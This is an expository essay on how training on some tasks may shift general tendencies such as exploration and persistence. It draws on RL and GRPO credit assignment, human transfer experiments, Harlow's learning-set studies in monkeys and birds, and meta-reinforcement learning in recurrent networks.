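# How training on some tasks changes general tendencies such as exploration and persistence

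## What a general disposition is and how its transfer is measured

A general disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many different tasks. A persistent person, for example, tries again after almost any failure, whether with a jammed lock or an exam. Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether practice on some tasks can build such tendencies, and machine learning researchers now ask the same about artificial neural networks. Training a network on particular tasks may also change how it behaves on tasks it was not trained on, including how widely it explores, how long it keeps trying, when it changes course and how honest it is. Transfer is a change in behaviour on one task caused by training on another. It can be positive, negative or zero, and the main difficulty in studying it is separating it from everything else that happens during training.

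### Terms from machine learning

A task is a problem plus some way of judging the outcome, such as a maze with food at the end or a sum with a known answer. The agent is the learner, animal or program, that works on the task, and the environment is everything outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (RL), describes a loop in which the agent acts and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize over time. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. RL changes the policy so that rewarded actions become more likely.

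*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. It observes the temperature, can only turn the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater more or less at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, it learns a rule like "on below 70, off otherwise" without anyone programming it in.

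A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of values, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France might simply continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate example answers, after which it replies that the capital is Paris. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, in which the model writes its own attempts and a scorer rewards the good ones. Lambert describes much of this later training as amplifying behaviour that the base model already had, though he thinks the description fits light training better than the very large RL runs behind leading models. With either kind of training, a tendency may be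 older than the training that seems to have produced it, so an experimenter has to measure it beforehand.

Much of the RL that developers now apply to language models compares several attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's mean reward (the original method also divides by the spread of the rewards). For example, if the model attempts a sum four times and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single success makes the mean 0.25. The success then gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and the training step makes text like the successful attempt more likely. The credit applies to the whole attempt, so if the model went wrong, noticed, and started again before reaching the right answer, starting again also becomes more likely.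 Training for correct answers can change a tendency in this way. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When each of G attempts has a chance p of success, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about 0.66 for groups of four on a problem that the model solves one time in ten. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four from one training run on school mathematics problems and found that 69% had zero credit throughout, mostly because every attempt had failed. When they replaced the mean with a fixed reference point, so that a right answer always earned +1 and a wrong one −1, average accuracy after training was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% when they used the mean.

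### Disposition, skill, habit and stated goal

A skill is the ability to do a particular kind of task well, whether or not a person tends to use it. An accountant may be able to find any error in a ledger but seldom look for one. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, measured ability and tendency separately in school students. They measured cognitive capacity with 18 timed pattern puzzles. They measured thinking disposition, the tendency to use that capacity, with three questions that each invite a quick wrong answer, and counted only those answers. Ignoring other mistakes keeps weak arithmetic from being mistaken for haste, although three questions give only a coarse measure.

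A habit is tied to one cue. A rat that presses a lever again whenever a light comes on may not try again when a door sticks. Similarly, a language model might recheck its work on anything that looks like a school mathematics problem but never on a legal question. An experimenter can tell a habit from a disposition by changing the cue while keeping the need for the behaviour, then checking whether the behaviour still occurs.

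Persistence has to be measured by what an agent does rather than what it says it will do, because training can change one without changing the other. A model may write that it will keep going until the program runs, and then stop after one attempt. The useful figure is the share of failures after which the agent tries again, across several kinds of task. A count of retries would make an agent that fails more often look more persistent than it is, because it has more chances to retry.

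Exploration, acting to gain information rather than to collect the best known reward, is a harder case. Suppose an agent that has practised on many puzzles now solves new ones in 20 steps instead of 50. It may explore more, looking behind several doors before it commits to one. It may explore better, with each look ruling out more possibilities. Or it may know more, for instance that red keys open red doors, and so hardly need to explore. Only the first is a change of disposition, while the second is a gain in skill and the third a gain in knowledge. The step count alone doesn't show which of these happened, and it could fall even if the agent explores less.

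Other measurements can show whether an agent's advantage comes from knowledge or from how it explores. If the experimenter scrambles the colours so that they no longer match keys to doors, an advantage that came from knowledge disappears. The experimenter can measure the amount of exploration by counting the steps that could bring information but no immediate reward, and its quality by counting the possibilities that each of those steps eliminates. It also helps to include some puzzles in which exploring has no net benefit, because the agent can already see the answer or because each look loses more reward than it could gain. An agent with a better sense of when to explore will stop looking in those puzzles, while one that merely tends to explore will keep opening doors.

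### Formal discipline and common elements

The doctrine of formal discipline holds that practice strengthens general faculties of the mind, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. On this view, a student who works hard at Latin grammar improves their attention and memory in general, and benefits from this in any later work. Attridge and Inglis trace the doctrine back to Plato, who thought that training in arithmetic makes even dull people quicker, and to John Locke, who recommended mathematics to make people reasonable. The doctrine also influenced education in practice. *Report on a Course of Liberal Education*, which the Yale faculty issued in 1828, named "the discipline and the furniture of the mind" as the two aims of study, meaning its powers and its stock of knowledge, and ranked discipline as perhaps the more important.

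In 1901, the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested the doctrine in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* by measuring people on one task, training them on a closely related one, and then measuring them on the first task again. In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes, then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres for roughly one to two thousand trials, checking the true area after each guess. By the end of practice, their average errors on rectangles in the tested range of sizes were between 0.4 and 4.0 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of the same sizes, their errors after training were between 5.2 and 21.0 square centimetres, and two of the six did worse than before training. Most of the six also became less accurate on rectangles of the practised shape once they could no longer check each guess.

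Experiments on attention had similar results. Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking certain words on printed pages. After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one person needed 30% less time for verbs and made half as many errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell by only 3% and the errors rose from 15 to 50. This is hard to explain if practice had strengthened a general power of observation.

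Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads "only where identical elements are concerned in the influencing and influenced function". An element might be an idea. For example, someone who has learnt what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it. An element might also be moving the eyes along a column of print, or attending to the letter e in two different marking tasks. The theory predicts no transfer between tasks that share no element, even if psychologists give them similar names.

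One of the six people in the area experiment, recorded as "Be.", complicates this. Be. cut the average error on the unpractised shapes from 28.0 to 5.2, by far the largest gain. According to Thorndike and Woodworth, Be. had noticed during training a constant tendency to err in one direction and had got used to allowing for it. They reasonably classed this habit as an identical element, but allowing for one's own bias is useful on any shape, and perhaps on any estimate, so it is close to a general disposition. The common-elements theory therefore does not rule dispositions out. If "after a failure, go back and check" can count as an element that two tasks share, then a tendency to check can spread from one to the other. It remains unclear how abstract an element can be before a learner stops transferring it.

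The experiments were weak by later standards. Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough and warned readers not to take individual records too seriously. They also pointed out that they had tested people's ability at new tasks, not their ability to improve. Practice on one task might help a person learn a new one faster even if they start out no better at it, an effect Harry Harlow later found in monkeys.

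Modern evidence from people mostly counts against formal discipline. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reviewed studies of memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. They combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering almost 22,000 participants, and distinguished near transfer, between closely related tasks, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. They found near transfer, but far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with an active control group, which did some alternative activity, and corrected for positive results being more likely to be published. For chess, only a few studies had active control groups. The studies also mainly measured cognitive ability and school achievement, so the effect of training on tendencies such as persistence remains largely untested.

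Attridge and Inglis came nearer to testing a disposition. They followed 44 students of mathematics and 38 students of English literature, most of them aged 16 or 17, through a year of school. The mathematics students changed more in how they reasoned from "if" statements, although their course contained no lessons in logic and only one of 929 recent examination questions had used an explicit "if... then" sentence. They moved towards treating "if p then q" as irrelevant when p is false, whereas logicians count it as true. Scores for cognitive capacity and for thinking disposition rose slightly in both groups, and the increases did not differ significantly between them. Studying mathematics therefore seems to have changed abstract reasoning, but there was no sign that a change in general disposition was responsible. The students had chosen their own subjects, and those in mathematics scored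 higher on both measures from the start, so statistical adjustment cannot fully rule out that existing differences between the groups explain the result.

### Designs that isolate a disposition

Taking a test once changes how people do on it the second time, even without training. Thorndike and Woodworth had eight other people take three of the word-marking tests twice with no training in between. The second time, they took 95%, 91% and 86% of their original time and missed more words. Without an untrained group, an experimenter would credit the training with gains in speed that came from having taken the test before.

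A control group that does nothing between the tests differs from the trained group in too many ways. Trained people have spent hours with an experimenter, and they probably expect to improve. Giving the control group an activity removes some of these differences, but the activity must be chosen carefully. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* describes the trade-off for memory exercises that get harder as the learner improves. Using the same exercise at a fixed difficulty keeps the tasks and materials identical across groups. Using an entirely different exercise that also gets harder matches motivation better, because it is as engaging and believable as the real training. Expectations don't affect neural networks, but the choice of materials still matters, because a control trained on other problems in the same format will rule out more explanations than one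 trained on something unrelated.

If an experimenter trains an agent on some puzzles and tests it on others from the same collection, the two sets share most of their elements, so success shows little about a general tendency. Researchers therefore often leave a whole family of tasks out of training. For example, an agent might train on mazes, card games and word puzzles, then be tested on locks and keys. Researchers call such tests out-of-domain, and tests inside the trained range in-domain. They can repeat the experiment with each family left out in turn, in case locks and keys happen to resemble one of the trained families. However, people still have to judge what counts as a family, and they may overlook features that the tasks share, such as the screen layout or the wording of the instructions.

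Yoked controls help separate the effect of training from the effect of the successes and failures that come with it. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether working hard for rewards makes rats more persistent. A rat that must press a lever twenty times for each pellet also waits longer between pellets than one that presses once, and the waiting alone might change its behaviour. Each hard-working rat is therefore paired with a partner that receives a pellet whenever the first rat earns one, but has to press at most once for it. Both rats experience the same successes and gaps, but only one has to work hard. Studies of effort training in animals and people rely on such comparisons. The match is never perfect, because the partner also has less control over when the pellet arrives, which could itself affect persistence.

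With networks, computation needs the same care. Training on hard tasks often means longer attempts, which add text and processing for the same number of problems. The control should receive the same amount of both. At test time, both agents need the same allowance of steps, because an agent with more room to retry will tend to retry more. Unequal training can reverse a comparison, as the experiments of Nie and colleagues show. With four attempts per problem, their fixed reference point reached 73.8% accuracy and the usual group mean, in the version they used, reached 28.4%. With eight attempts, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%. Comparing the fixed reference at four attempts with the group mean at eight would wrongly rank the group mean higher, only because it had twice as many attempts to learn from.

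### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent initially retries after 30% of its failures in each of two task families, A and B. The experimenter trains one copy of the agent on A and a control copy for the same length of time on easy tasks from neither family.

| Retries after a failure | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| After training on A | 80% | 45% |
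| After equally long training on easy tasks | not measured | 40% |

Training on A raised the retry rate in B by 15 points, but the control gained 10 points in B without training on A. Those 10 points come from whatever the two kinds of training have in common, perhaps familiarity with the task controls or a general drift towards longer attempts. Only the remaining 5 points are due to the content of the training on A. That is a tenth of the 50 points gained in A itself, but finding the true proportion requires measuring the control in A as well.

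A five-point difference is also hard to detect. If each copy fails 200 times in B, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a difference due to chance alone) is about 5 points, so the result could easily be noise. With 1,000 failures each, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. But recording more failures does not reduce the variation between training runs, which can be large. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, seven runs of the same method that differed only in their random starting point reached accuracies from 64.6% to 90.1%, so comparing a single trained copy with a single control would not be enough.

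The retry rate can also mislead if training on A makes the agent better at B. The agent's remaining failures will then be on the hardest problems in B, where trying again may be less attractive or less useful. As a result, the retry rates before and after training are measured on different sets of problems. The experimenter can avoid this by arranging failures in advance, for example with a lock that stays shut for the first two attempts whatever the agent does, so that every copy of the agent fails at the same points.

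Even if the extra 5 points were reliable, their cause would be unclear, because A was harder than the control's tasks and led to more failures during training. A yoked copy, which would train on the easy tasks but receive the same sequence of successes and failures as the copy trained on A, could help identify the cause. If it also reached 45% in B, that sequence would be enough to explain the extra 5 points without the demands of A.

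## How practice on many problems teaches animals to learn

Thorndike and Woodworth measured whether people started out better at a new task, not whether they went on to learn it faster. In the 1940s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow found that practice made rhesus monkeys learn new problems much faster. After a few hundred similar problems, they could usually solve a new one after a single trial. Harlow said the monkeys had acquired a learning set, and he described the process as learning to learn. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, notes that Gregory Bateson had already used that phrase in 1942 and had drawn hypothetical graphs that closely resemble Harlow's later results.

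### Harlow's experiment

Harlow published the experiment in 1949, and Medin (1972) reviewed it and two decades of later work in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*. Each problem began with two objects that the monkey had not seen before, such as a cup and a wooden block, each covering a shallow well. The experimenter put food under one of them. The monkey could move only one object per trial, and it took the food if it was there. On the next trial the food was under the same object, although the two objects might have switched sides. After a few trials, often six, the experimenter brought out a new pair.

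On the first trial of a problem the monkey can only guess, so it is right about half the time however much practice it has had. The outcome shows which object is rewarded, so on the second trial the monkey should repeat its choice if it found food and switch if it didn't. A perfect learner would therefore score 50% on trial 1 and 100% on trial 2, which is why researchers usually judge learning sets by trial 2.

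Harlow gave the monkeys 344 problems. They averaged 52% correct on trial 2 of the first 8 problems, barely better than guessing, and improved gradually over the later trials. They averaged over 90% on trial 2 of the last 112 problems. Medin rules out two other explanations for this improvement. The monkeys could not have learned that a particular feature always marked the correct object, because a colour that went with food in one problem might go with an empty well in the next. They also weren't just getting used to the apparatus, because monkeys in these experiments normally practise moving objects and picking up food before the first problem.

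Learning a single problem and getting better at learning seem to be partly separate abilities. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared infant monkeys aged 60 to 360 days. Their ability to learn a first problem levelled off at about 150 days. But even the oldest infants formed learning sets less well than adults, and the youngest hardly formed them at all.

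### Losing the wrong tendencies

In 1950, Harlow analysed the mistakes that monkeys made while forming a learning set and found four patterns, which he called error factors. In stimulus perseveration, a monkey keeps choosing the wrong object because it likes that object or dislikes the other one. In position preference, it keeps choosing the same side, though this accounted for few of the monkeys' errors. Differential cue errors occur when the monkey can't yet tell whether the object or its position matters. If the food was under the object on the left, the monkey may choose wrongly when that object first changes sides. In a response shift, the monkey switches to the other object after the first has already yielded food, which Harlow put down to a tendency to explore.

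According to Harlow's theory, the correct response is available from the start but competes with these other responses, and practice inhibits them until only the correct one is left. Learning to learn would then consist largely of losing tendencies. One of them is exploration, which is useless here once the monkey has found the food, because the other object must be empty. If Harlow was right, this training made the monkeys explore less.

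The evidence that the tendencies disappear is mixed. Harlow found that differential cue errors became rarer with practice, but so did errors in general. Davis, McDowell and Thorson, whose 1953 study Medin cites, compared errors on trials where the correct object first changed sides with errors on similar trials where it stayed on the same side. The ratio of the first to the second did not fall with practice, and may have risen. The monkeys had become more accurate overall, but differential cue errors had not declined relative to other errors.

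Monkeys also seem to keep exploring through much of the training. Early on, they do better on trial 2 if their first choice was right, but later they do better if it was wrong. One likely reason is that beginners stick to objects they like, which helps only when the liked object is correct, whereas experienced monkeys still sometimes try the other object after a success. Medin also reports that experienced monkeys remain attracted to new objects under some conditions. Even if a monkey made fewer response shifts in the test apparatus, that would not show that it had become less exploratory elsewhere.

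*Perceptual response patterns in rhesus macaque attentional set shifting*, a recent study of a related task, supports Harlow on position preference. It reports that macaques relying on position did worse, while the better performers showed no detectable pattern of this sort.

### Suppressed transfer from earlier problems

Another possibility is that the monkeys learned to stop carrying answers over from one problem to the next. Old answers don't help with new objects, and they could mislead a monkey if a new object looks like an old one. Arthur Riopelle proposed in 1953 that monkeys gradually suppress such transfer and come to treat each problem as independent. Harlow held a similar view and doubted that the monkeys would do much better than chance if they were given their old problems again.

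Riopelle tested the idea with reversals, in which familiar objects return but the food is now under the one that used to be wrong. A monkey that remembers the old answer nearly always fails on the first trial of a reversal, while one that treats the problem as new is right half the time. Riopelle gave monkeys six problems a day for 63 days, and the sixth was always a reversal of the first or fourth. At first the monkeys chose wrongly on 80% of the reversals' first trials. By the end they did so on 60%, much closer to the 50% expected if they treated each reversal as a new problem.

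However, Stollnitz and Schrier pointed out that Riopelle's monkeys had largely formed their learning sets before their errors on reversals began to fall, so suppression could not have caused the learning sets. They also tested monkeys that already had learning sets. These monkeys averaged only 17% correct on the first trial of reversals, so they clearly remembered the old answers and were still acting on them. With long practice on reversals, rhesus monkeys did improve, and one scored significantly above 50%. A monkey that had merely stopped using its memory could not have done this, so this one must have learned that when familiar objects come back, the answer has changed.

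Direct tests of memory also show that monkeys can learn how to approach new problems without forgetting the answers to old ones. In one study that Medin reviews, the experimenters accidentally repeated 90 old problems after a month, and young monkeys scored above chance on the first trial. In another, four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs were still about 90% correct after 30 to 210 days.

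### Win-stay, lose-shift

The best-known explanation is that monkeys learn a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means choosing the same object again if it had food under it and otherwise choosing the other. Marvin Levine, a student of Harlow's, proposed in 1959 that reward strengthens whole rules of this kind, not just individual choices. Following win-stay, lose-shift brings food on every trial after the first. Always choosing the left side, or whichever object the monkey prefers, brings food only about half the time, so monkeys gradually stop following these rules. Levine estimated from monkeys' sequences of choices how often they followed each rule, and the estimates predicted other sequences well. Apart from random choices, the only patterns with estimates above zero were a preference for one side, a preference for one object, and win-stay, lose-shift. This does not fit well with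 Harlow's view that monkeys have a separate tendency to explore after a success.

*Structure learning in action* gives a similarly abstract explanation, in which practice across problems teaches the monkeys the structure of the task, that one object brings food and the other does not. In each problem, they then only have to find out which object brings food.

Other experiments show that food can act as information about what to do next. Researchers gave separate groups of monkeys two-trial problems with different rules. Under win-shift, a monkey always found food on the first trial and then had to choose the other object. Under lose-stay, it found nothing and then had to choose the same object again. Monkeys could learn both of these rules, as well as win-stay and lose-shift. Win-stay was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments the monkeys never learned it, although it should have been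 the easiest if food automatically strengthened the choice before it. Medin suggests that an attraction to novelty may be involved but says there is no clear explanation. Riopelle also found that a marble on the first trial worked at least as well as food as a signal for which object to choose.

Monkeys could learn either to stay with a choice that had just failed, which is a very small form of persistence, or to switch to another, depending on which their training rewarded.

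To follow win-stay, lose-shift, an animal must know the rule and remember what happened on the last trial. Lougee (1971), in *Retention of information by object discrimination learning set experienced northern bluejays*, tested the two separately. Five blue jays had practised on 400 to 700 problems. After five months without practice, they scored 67% on trial 2 of the first 12 new problems, a level that untrained jays reach only after at least 100 problems. But when Lougee put a delay within a problem, the jays forgot within minutes which object was correct. Lougee also cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys kept their learning sets over eight weeks. They scored 83% on the first 16 new problems and 97% on the next 16, compared with about 90% before the break.

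Kamil and Mauldin (1975), in *Intraproblem retention during learning-set acquisition in bluejays*, found that this rapid forgetting develops with practice. They gave four untrained jays 288 problems and sometimes made them wait up to five minutes within a problem. During the first 96 problems, the birds forgot almost nothing over five minutes, but later they forgot a great deal. When the wait followed five correct choices in a row, the birds' scores at five minutes were significantly higher early in training than later. Inexperienced jays may slowly build a lasting preference for the correct object, while experienced ones rely on a short-lived memory of the last trial. Kamil and Mauldin also considered whether memories of earlier problems were interfering. A 30-day break should have reduced such interference, but the birds, of which only three remained, forgot just as rapidly afterwards.

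Hassett's *Change in the relative contributions of habit and working memory* reached a similar conclusion about repeated reversals. Novices seemed to respond from habit, while experts seemed to use working memory, which briefly holds information in use. Relying on working memory also helped experts apply what they had learned to new images.

Forgetting can also bring back tendencies that training seemed to have removed. In an unpublished 1966 study, Bessemer gave experienced monkeys three trials on a problem, which brought them to 93% correct, and tested them again after a delay. Lougee reports that after 24 hours they were 78% correct if their first choice had been right, but only 53% if it had been wrong. They had presumably first chosen the object they liked better, and went back to it as memory faded. The difference disappeared when Bessemer showed only one object on the first trial,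 so that the monkeys could not choose a favourite. Practice on hundreds of problems had evidently not erased their preferences, and the rule they had learned seems to have overridden those preferences only while they remembered what had just happened.

### Learning what to expect

Win-stay, lose-shift describes what an experienced animal does but not how it learned to do it. If monkeys had learned the rule in a fully general form, they should handle reversals almost perfectly from the start, because they would switch after a single failure. In several primate species, practice on ordinary problems helps with reversals, but the transfer is far from complete.

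Medin proposed a theory that doesn't rely on abstract rules. On each trial, the monkey scans four cues (the two objects and the two sides), anticipates how much reward each will bring, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. The outcome then raises or lowers what it expects from that cue and from cues that look similar (stimulus generalisation). After many problems, the monkey has found food under so many objects that it expects a large reward from any new one. Because these expectations attach to both objects, they don't favour the correct one, but they draw the monkey's attention to the objects and away from the sides. Once the monkey is comparing only the two objects, a single outcome is enough to make it prefer one of them.

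A simplified calculation shows how much a shift in attention alone could raise accuracy. Suppose that from trial 2 onward, a monkey chooses by object on a share *a* of trials and is always right on those. On the rest, it chooses by side and is right half the time. Its accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, or (1 + *a*)/2. Raising *a* from 4% to 80% would lift accuracy from 52% to 90% without the monkey getting any better at learning about objects. Monkeys also make errors by sticking to favourite objects, so a shift in attention can't be the full explanation.

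In computer simulations, Medin's model reproduced the usual learning curves, a mix of error factors like that of real monkeys, and the change from doing better after a success to doing better after a failure. In Medin's view, practice changes the monkey's expectations of reward more than its way of learning. Many models can fit such curves, though, and Medin acknowledged that this one still needed testing. The model also doesn't obviously explain the jays' increasingly rapid forgetting, which makes sense if experienced birds follow a rule that depends on remembering the last outcome. But the model does show that fast learning on new problems, even when it looks like rule-following, doesn't prove that the animal has formed an abstract idea. The same caution applies to the neural networks that researchers have since trained on versions of Harlow's task.

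### How varied the practice must be

Harlow's monkeys trained with hundreds of different objects, but it was not clear that they needed so many. Ronald Schusterman trained chimpanzees on a single problem, repeatedly reversing which object was correct. When the chimpanzees moved on to new objects, they immediately performed well on trial 2. These reversals also help monkeys with new objects, but much less.

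For monkeys, the amount of practice matters less than what it requires them to learn. Riopelle gave one group 2,000 trials on six problems whose answers never changed, and afterwards they formed learning sets no better than monkeys without this training. In a later study, Riopelle trained five monkeys with only four objects. Each object could be correct against each of the other three, making 12 problems, and the monkeys worked through all 12 in mixed order 18 times. They then did very well on new objects straight away.

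A monkey with six fixed problems can memorise the six correct objects. When the four objects appear in all pairings, each is right as often as it is wrong, so the monkey must rely on what has happened in the current problem. This fits the idea that the monkey learns a rule. It also fits Medin's theory, because every object sometimes brings food and the monkey comes to expect food from objects in general. However, the five monkeys had already learned 10 other problems, so training with the four objects may not have been enough on its own.

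Riopelle and Moon compared kinds of practice more directly in 1968. Two groups of stumptail monkeys received seven familiar problems and three new ones each day. The answers to the familiar problems stayed the same for one group and varied at random for the other. A third group received ten new problems each day. When all three groups then moved on to 50 problems with new objects, the third did significantly better than either of the others. Changing the answers to familiar problems was evidently less effective than introducing new objects. But the third group had also practiced only the kind of problem used in the test, so its advantage may have come from that rather than from variety.

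Even varied practice can slow later learning if there is nothing to learn from it. In a 1965 study, Rumbaugh and colleagues gave squirrel monkeys 3,000 trials in which half the choices brought food regardless of the object. The monkeys were then slower to form learning sets, whether they had seen one object or 500. They may have learned to ignore outcomes or to expect less from objects.

Learning sets carry over to somewhat different materials. Medin cites a small but reliable transfer between vision and touch, and transfer from problems with patterns to problems with objects. In another experiment, three monkeys practised on 168 colour problems before starting on shapes. Their trial 2 choices on the shape problems were at chance at first, but they formed a learning set for shapes faster than they had for colours. The experiment had no group that started with shapes, so the shapes may simply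 have been easier.

### Comparing species

The same procedure works with many species, so psychologists began using it to rank them. Thomas describes a graph of six species that Warren published in 1965. A rhesus monkey came first, with 85% correct on trial 2 after 400 problems. A rat and a squirrel came last, with 60% after 1,800. In 1970, Hodos extended the comparison to 16 species. A child with an IQ of 136 reached 100% after 100 problems, while a tree shrew was still at chance after 1,000.

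In 1974, Warren turned against using visual tasks to compare how well different species learn. Primates see colour, depth and fine detail better than most other mammals, so a low score on a visual task may come from poor eyesight rather than poor learning. Rats provide good evidence for this. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, describes a study in which rats chose correctly only about 75% of the time on trials 2 to 10, even after 78 problems with objects. When Slotnick and Katz used smells instead, rats improved much faster and rivalled monkeys.

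Bailey and Thomas had three rats choose among three scented ping-pong balls, two with the same smell and one with a different smell, which was always correct. On problems 16 to 60, the rats averaged 81% correct on trial 2, where chance was about 33%. But they never rose above chance on trial 1. They had learned to use the outcome of one trial to find the right smell, but not the rule that the odd ball is correct, which would have let them choose correctly on trial 1.

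How quickly animals learn a single problem is also an unreliable basis for ranking species. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* reports how many trials different species needed to learn one visual discrimination in studies from several laboratories. Spider monkeys took 177 on average, marmosets 180 and rhesus monkeys 200, but chimpanzees took 300 in one study and 1,260 in another. Ranking by these figures would place marmosets above chimpanzees in intelligence, which few people would accept, and the studies differed in their materials and in how strictly they defined success.

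The psychologist Euan Macphail went further than Warren and argued that most differences among vertebrates in such tests come from perception, movement and motivation, not intellect. Zentall has found this a useful challenge in work with pigeons, because it leads experimenters to look for conditions that suit the animal. But the claim is hard to refute, because a species that fails might always succeed at a better version of the task that nobody has tried. Zentall offers no general way to tell when to stop searching.

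## Learning to learn in neural networks

Artificial networks can also acquire something like Harlow's learning sets, and researchers can control exactly what changes in a network as it learns. Meta-learning is training on many tasks so that the trained system learns new ones faster. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does this with rewards. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) introduced closely related versions. Both groups used recurrent networks, which have a short-term memory because they carry some of their internal activity over from one step to the next. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had already trained such networks to learn new tasks, but their networks received the correct answer after every step. A network that receives only rewards also has to find out which actions are worth trying.

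### Two nested processes

Many of the experiments use bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among levers that each have an unknown chance of paying out. In the slow process, an ordinary RL algorithm gradually changes the network's weights across thousands of these problems, each with different payout chances.

The fast process, called in-context adaptation, runs within a single problem. At each step the network receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. These change its activity, which in turn changes its next choice. A network might try the left lever, get no reward, retain that result in its activity, and switch to the right lever, without any change to its weights. The experimenter clears the activity before each new problem, so only what is stored in the weights carries over.

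To check that the fast process works alone, researchers freeze the weights and give the network new problems. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 two-lever bandit problems of 100 pulls each, then tested them on 300 new ones with frozen weights. The networks still found the better lever, and they lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms designed by people. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, performance stayed at chance.

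The fast process can also differ from the algorithm that produced it. In another experiment, each lever's chance of giving a reward changed during the problem, slowly in some problems and quickly in others. The trained network gave more weight to recent outcomes when the chances were changing quickly, although its own rewards were its only evidence of the speed of change. So it had learned when to switch levers sooner, as well as which lever to pull.

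### Why the objective rewards early exploration

The slow process adjusts the weights, written θ, to maximise

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps in a task, and E is the average over tasks drawn at random from a training distribution D. Duan and colleagues also give later rewards slightly less weight. The sum covers the whole task, and the network can base each choice on everything it has observed since the task began. An early action can therefore be worth taking for the information it brings, even if it pays badly.

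One of Wang and colleagues' experiments makes this easy to calculate. Each task has eleven levers and allows five pulls. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1, and the position of the good lever changes from task to task. The eleventh lever gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the good lever (0.2 means the second lever, for example). On the first pull, an ordinary lever gives 1.4 on average, and the informative one only 0.55.

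An agent that pulls the informative lever first and the good lever four times earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. An agent that ignores the informative lever and tries the others until it finds the good one averages 11. Pulling the informative lever would be a mistake if the task lasted only one pull, but with two pulls, starting with it is already better, at 5.55 against 3.2. The informative lever would never be worth pulling for an agent without memory. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull it once at the start and then stay with the good lever.

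This objective does not reward exploration directly. The network explores because exploring raised total reward in training, and it should stop when more information would no longer increase that total. Duan and colleagues found signs of this in small random environments, each with ten situations and five possible actions. With only 10 attempts at each environment, their network's average total reward was 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. They think it did better by settling on good actions sooner, since 10 attempts were too few to learn the whole environment. With 100 attempts, the network did worse than the best hand-designed method, averaging 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9.

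Memory can also span several attempts. Duan and colleagues gave an agent two attempts at each maze, with the target in the same place both times and a small penalty for every step. The agent's successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. It usually searched for the target on the first attempt and went back to it on the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

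### Harlow's task in numbers

Harlow's task shows how much a network can gain by learning how to learn. Take a simple learner that keeps a value for each of the two objects, starting at 0. After each choice, it moves the chosen object's value a fraction of the way towards the reward, which is 1 for food and 0 for an empty well. With a learning rate of 0.1, finding food once raises the value from 0 to 0.1. The learner then chooses object A over object B with probability

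1 / (1 + e^(−3(V_A − V_B)))

where 3 is its choice sensitivity, meaning how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. After one reward the probability of choosing the right object again is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%. After five rewards in a row it is still only 77%. If the first choice finds nothing, the value stays at 0 and the next choice is a coin toss.

Raising the learning rate to 1 would improve the learner's average on trial 2 only to about 73%, because it would repeat a rewarded choice 95% of the time but still choose correctly only 50% of the time after an empty well. To do better, it has to use the fact that when one object is wrong, the other must be right. A learning rate of 1 would also hurt performance on levers that give rewards at random, since the learner's estimate for each lever would depend entirely on the last result. A network trained on many Harlow problems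 can approach 100% on trial 2 with its weights frozen, because the weights already contain the suitable learning rate and the fact about the two objects.

Wang and colleagues tested this with pictures on a simulated screen. In each problem, the network saw the same two pictures for up to ten trials, and their sides changed at random. It chose a picture by turning its view towards it, and earned 1 for the correct picture and −1 for the other. For the test, the researchers froze the weights and used 1,000 pictures that had not appeared in training. Successful networks followed win-stay, lose-shift and chose correctly from the second trial on. The same kind of system also solved a harder version, in which one picture stayed the same throughout a problem and the other was new on every trial. Depending on the problem, the network had to keep choosing the repeated picture or keep avoiding it.

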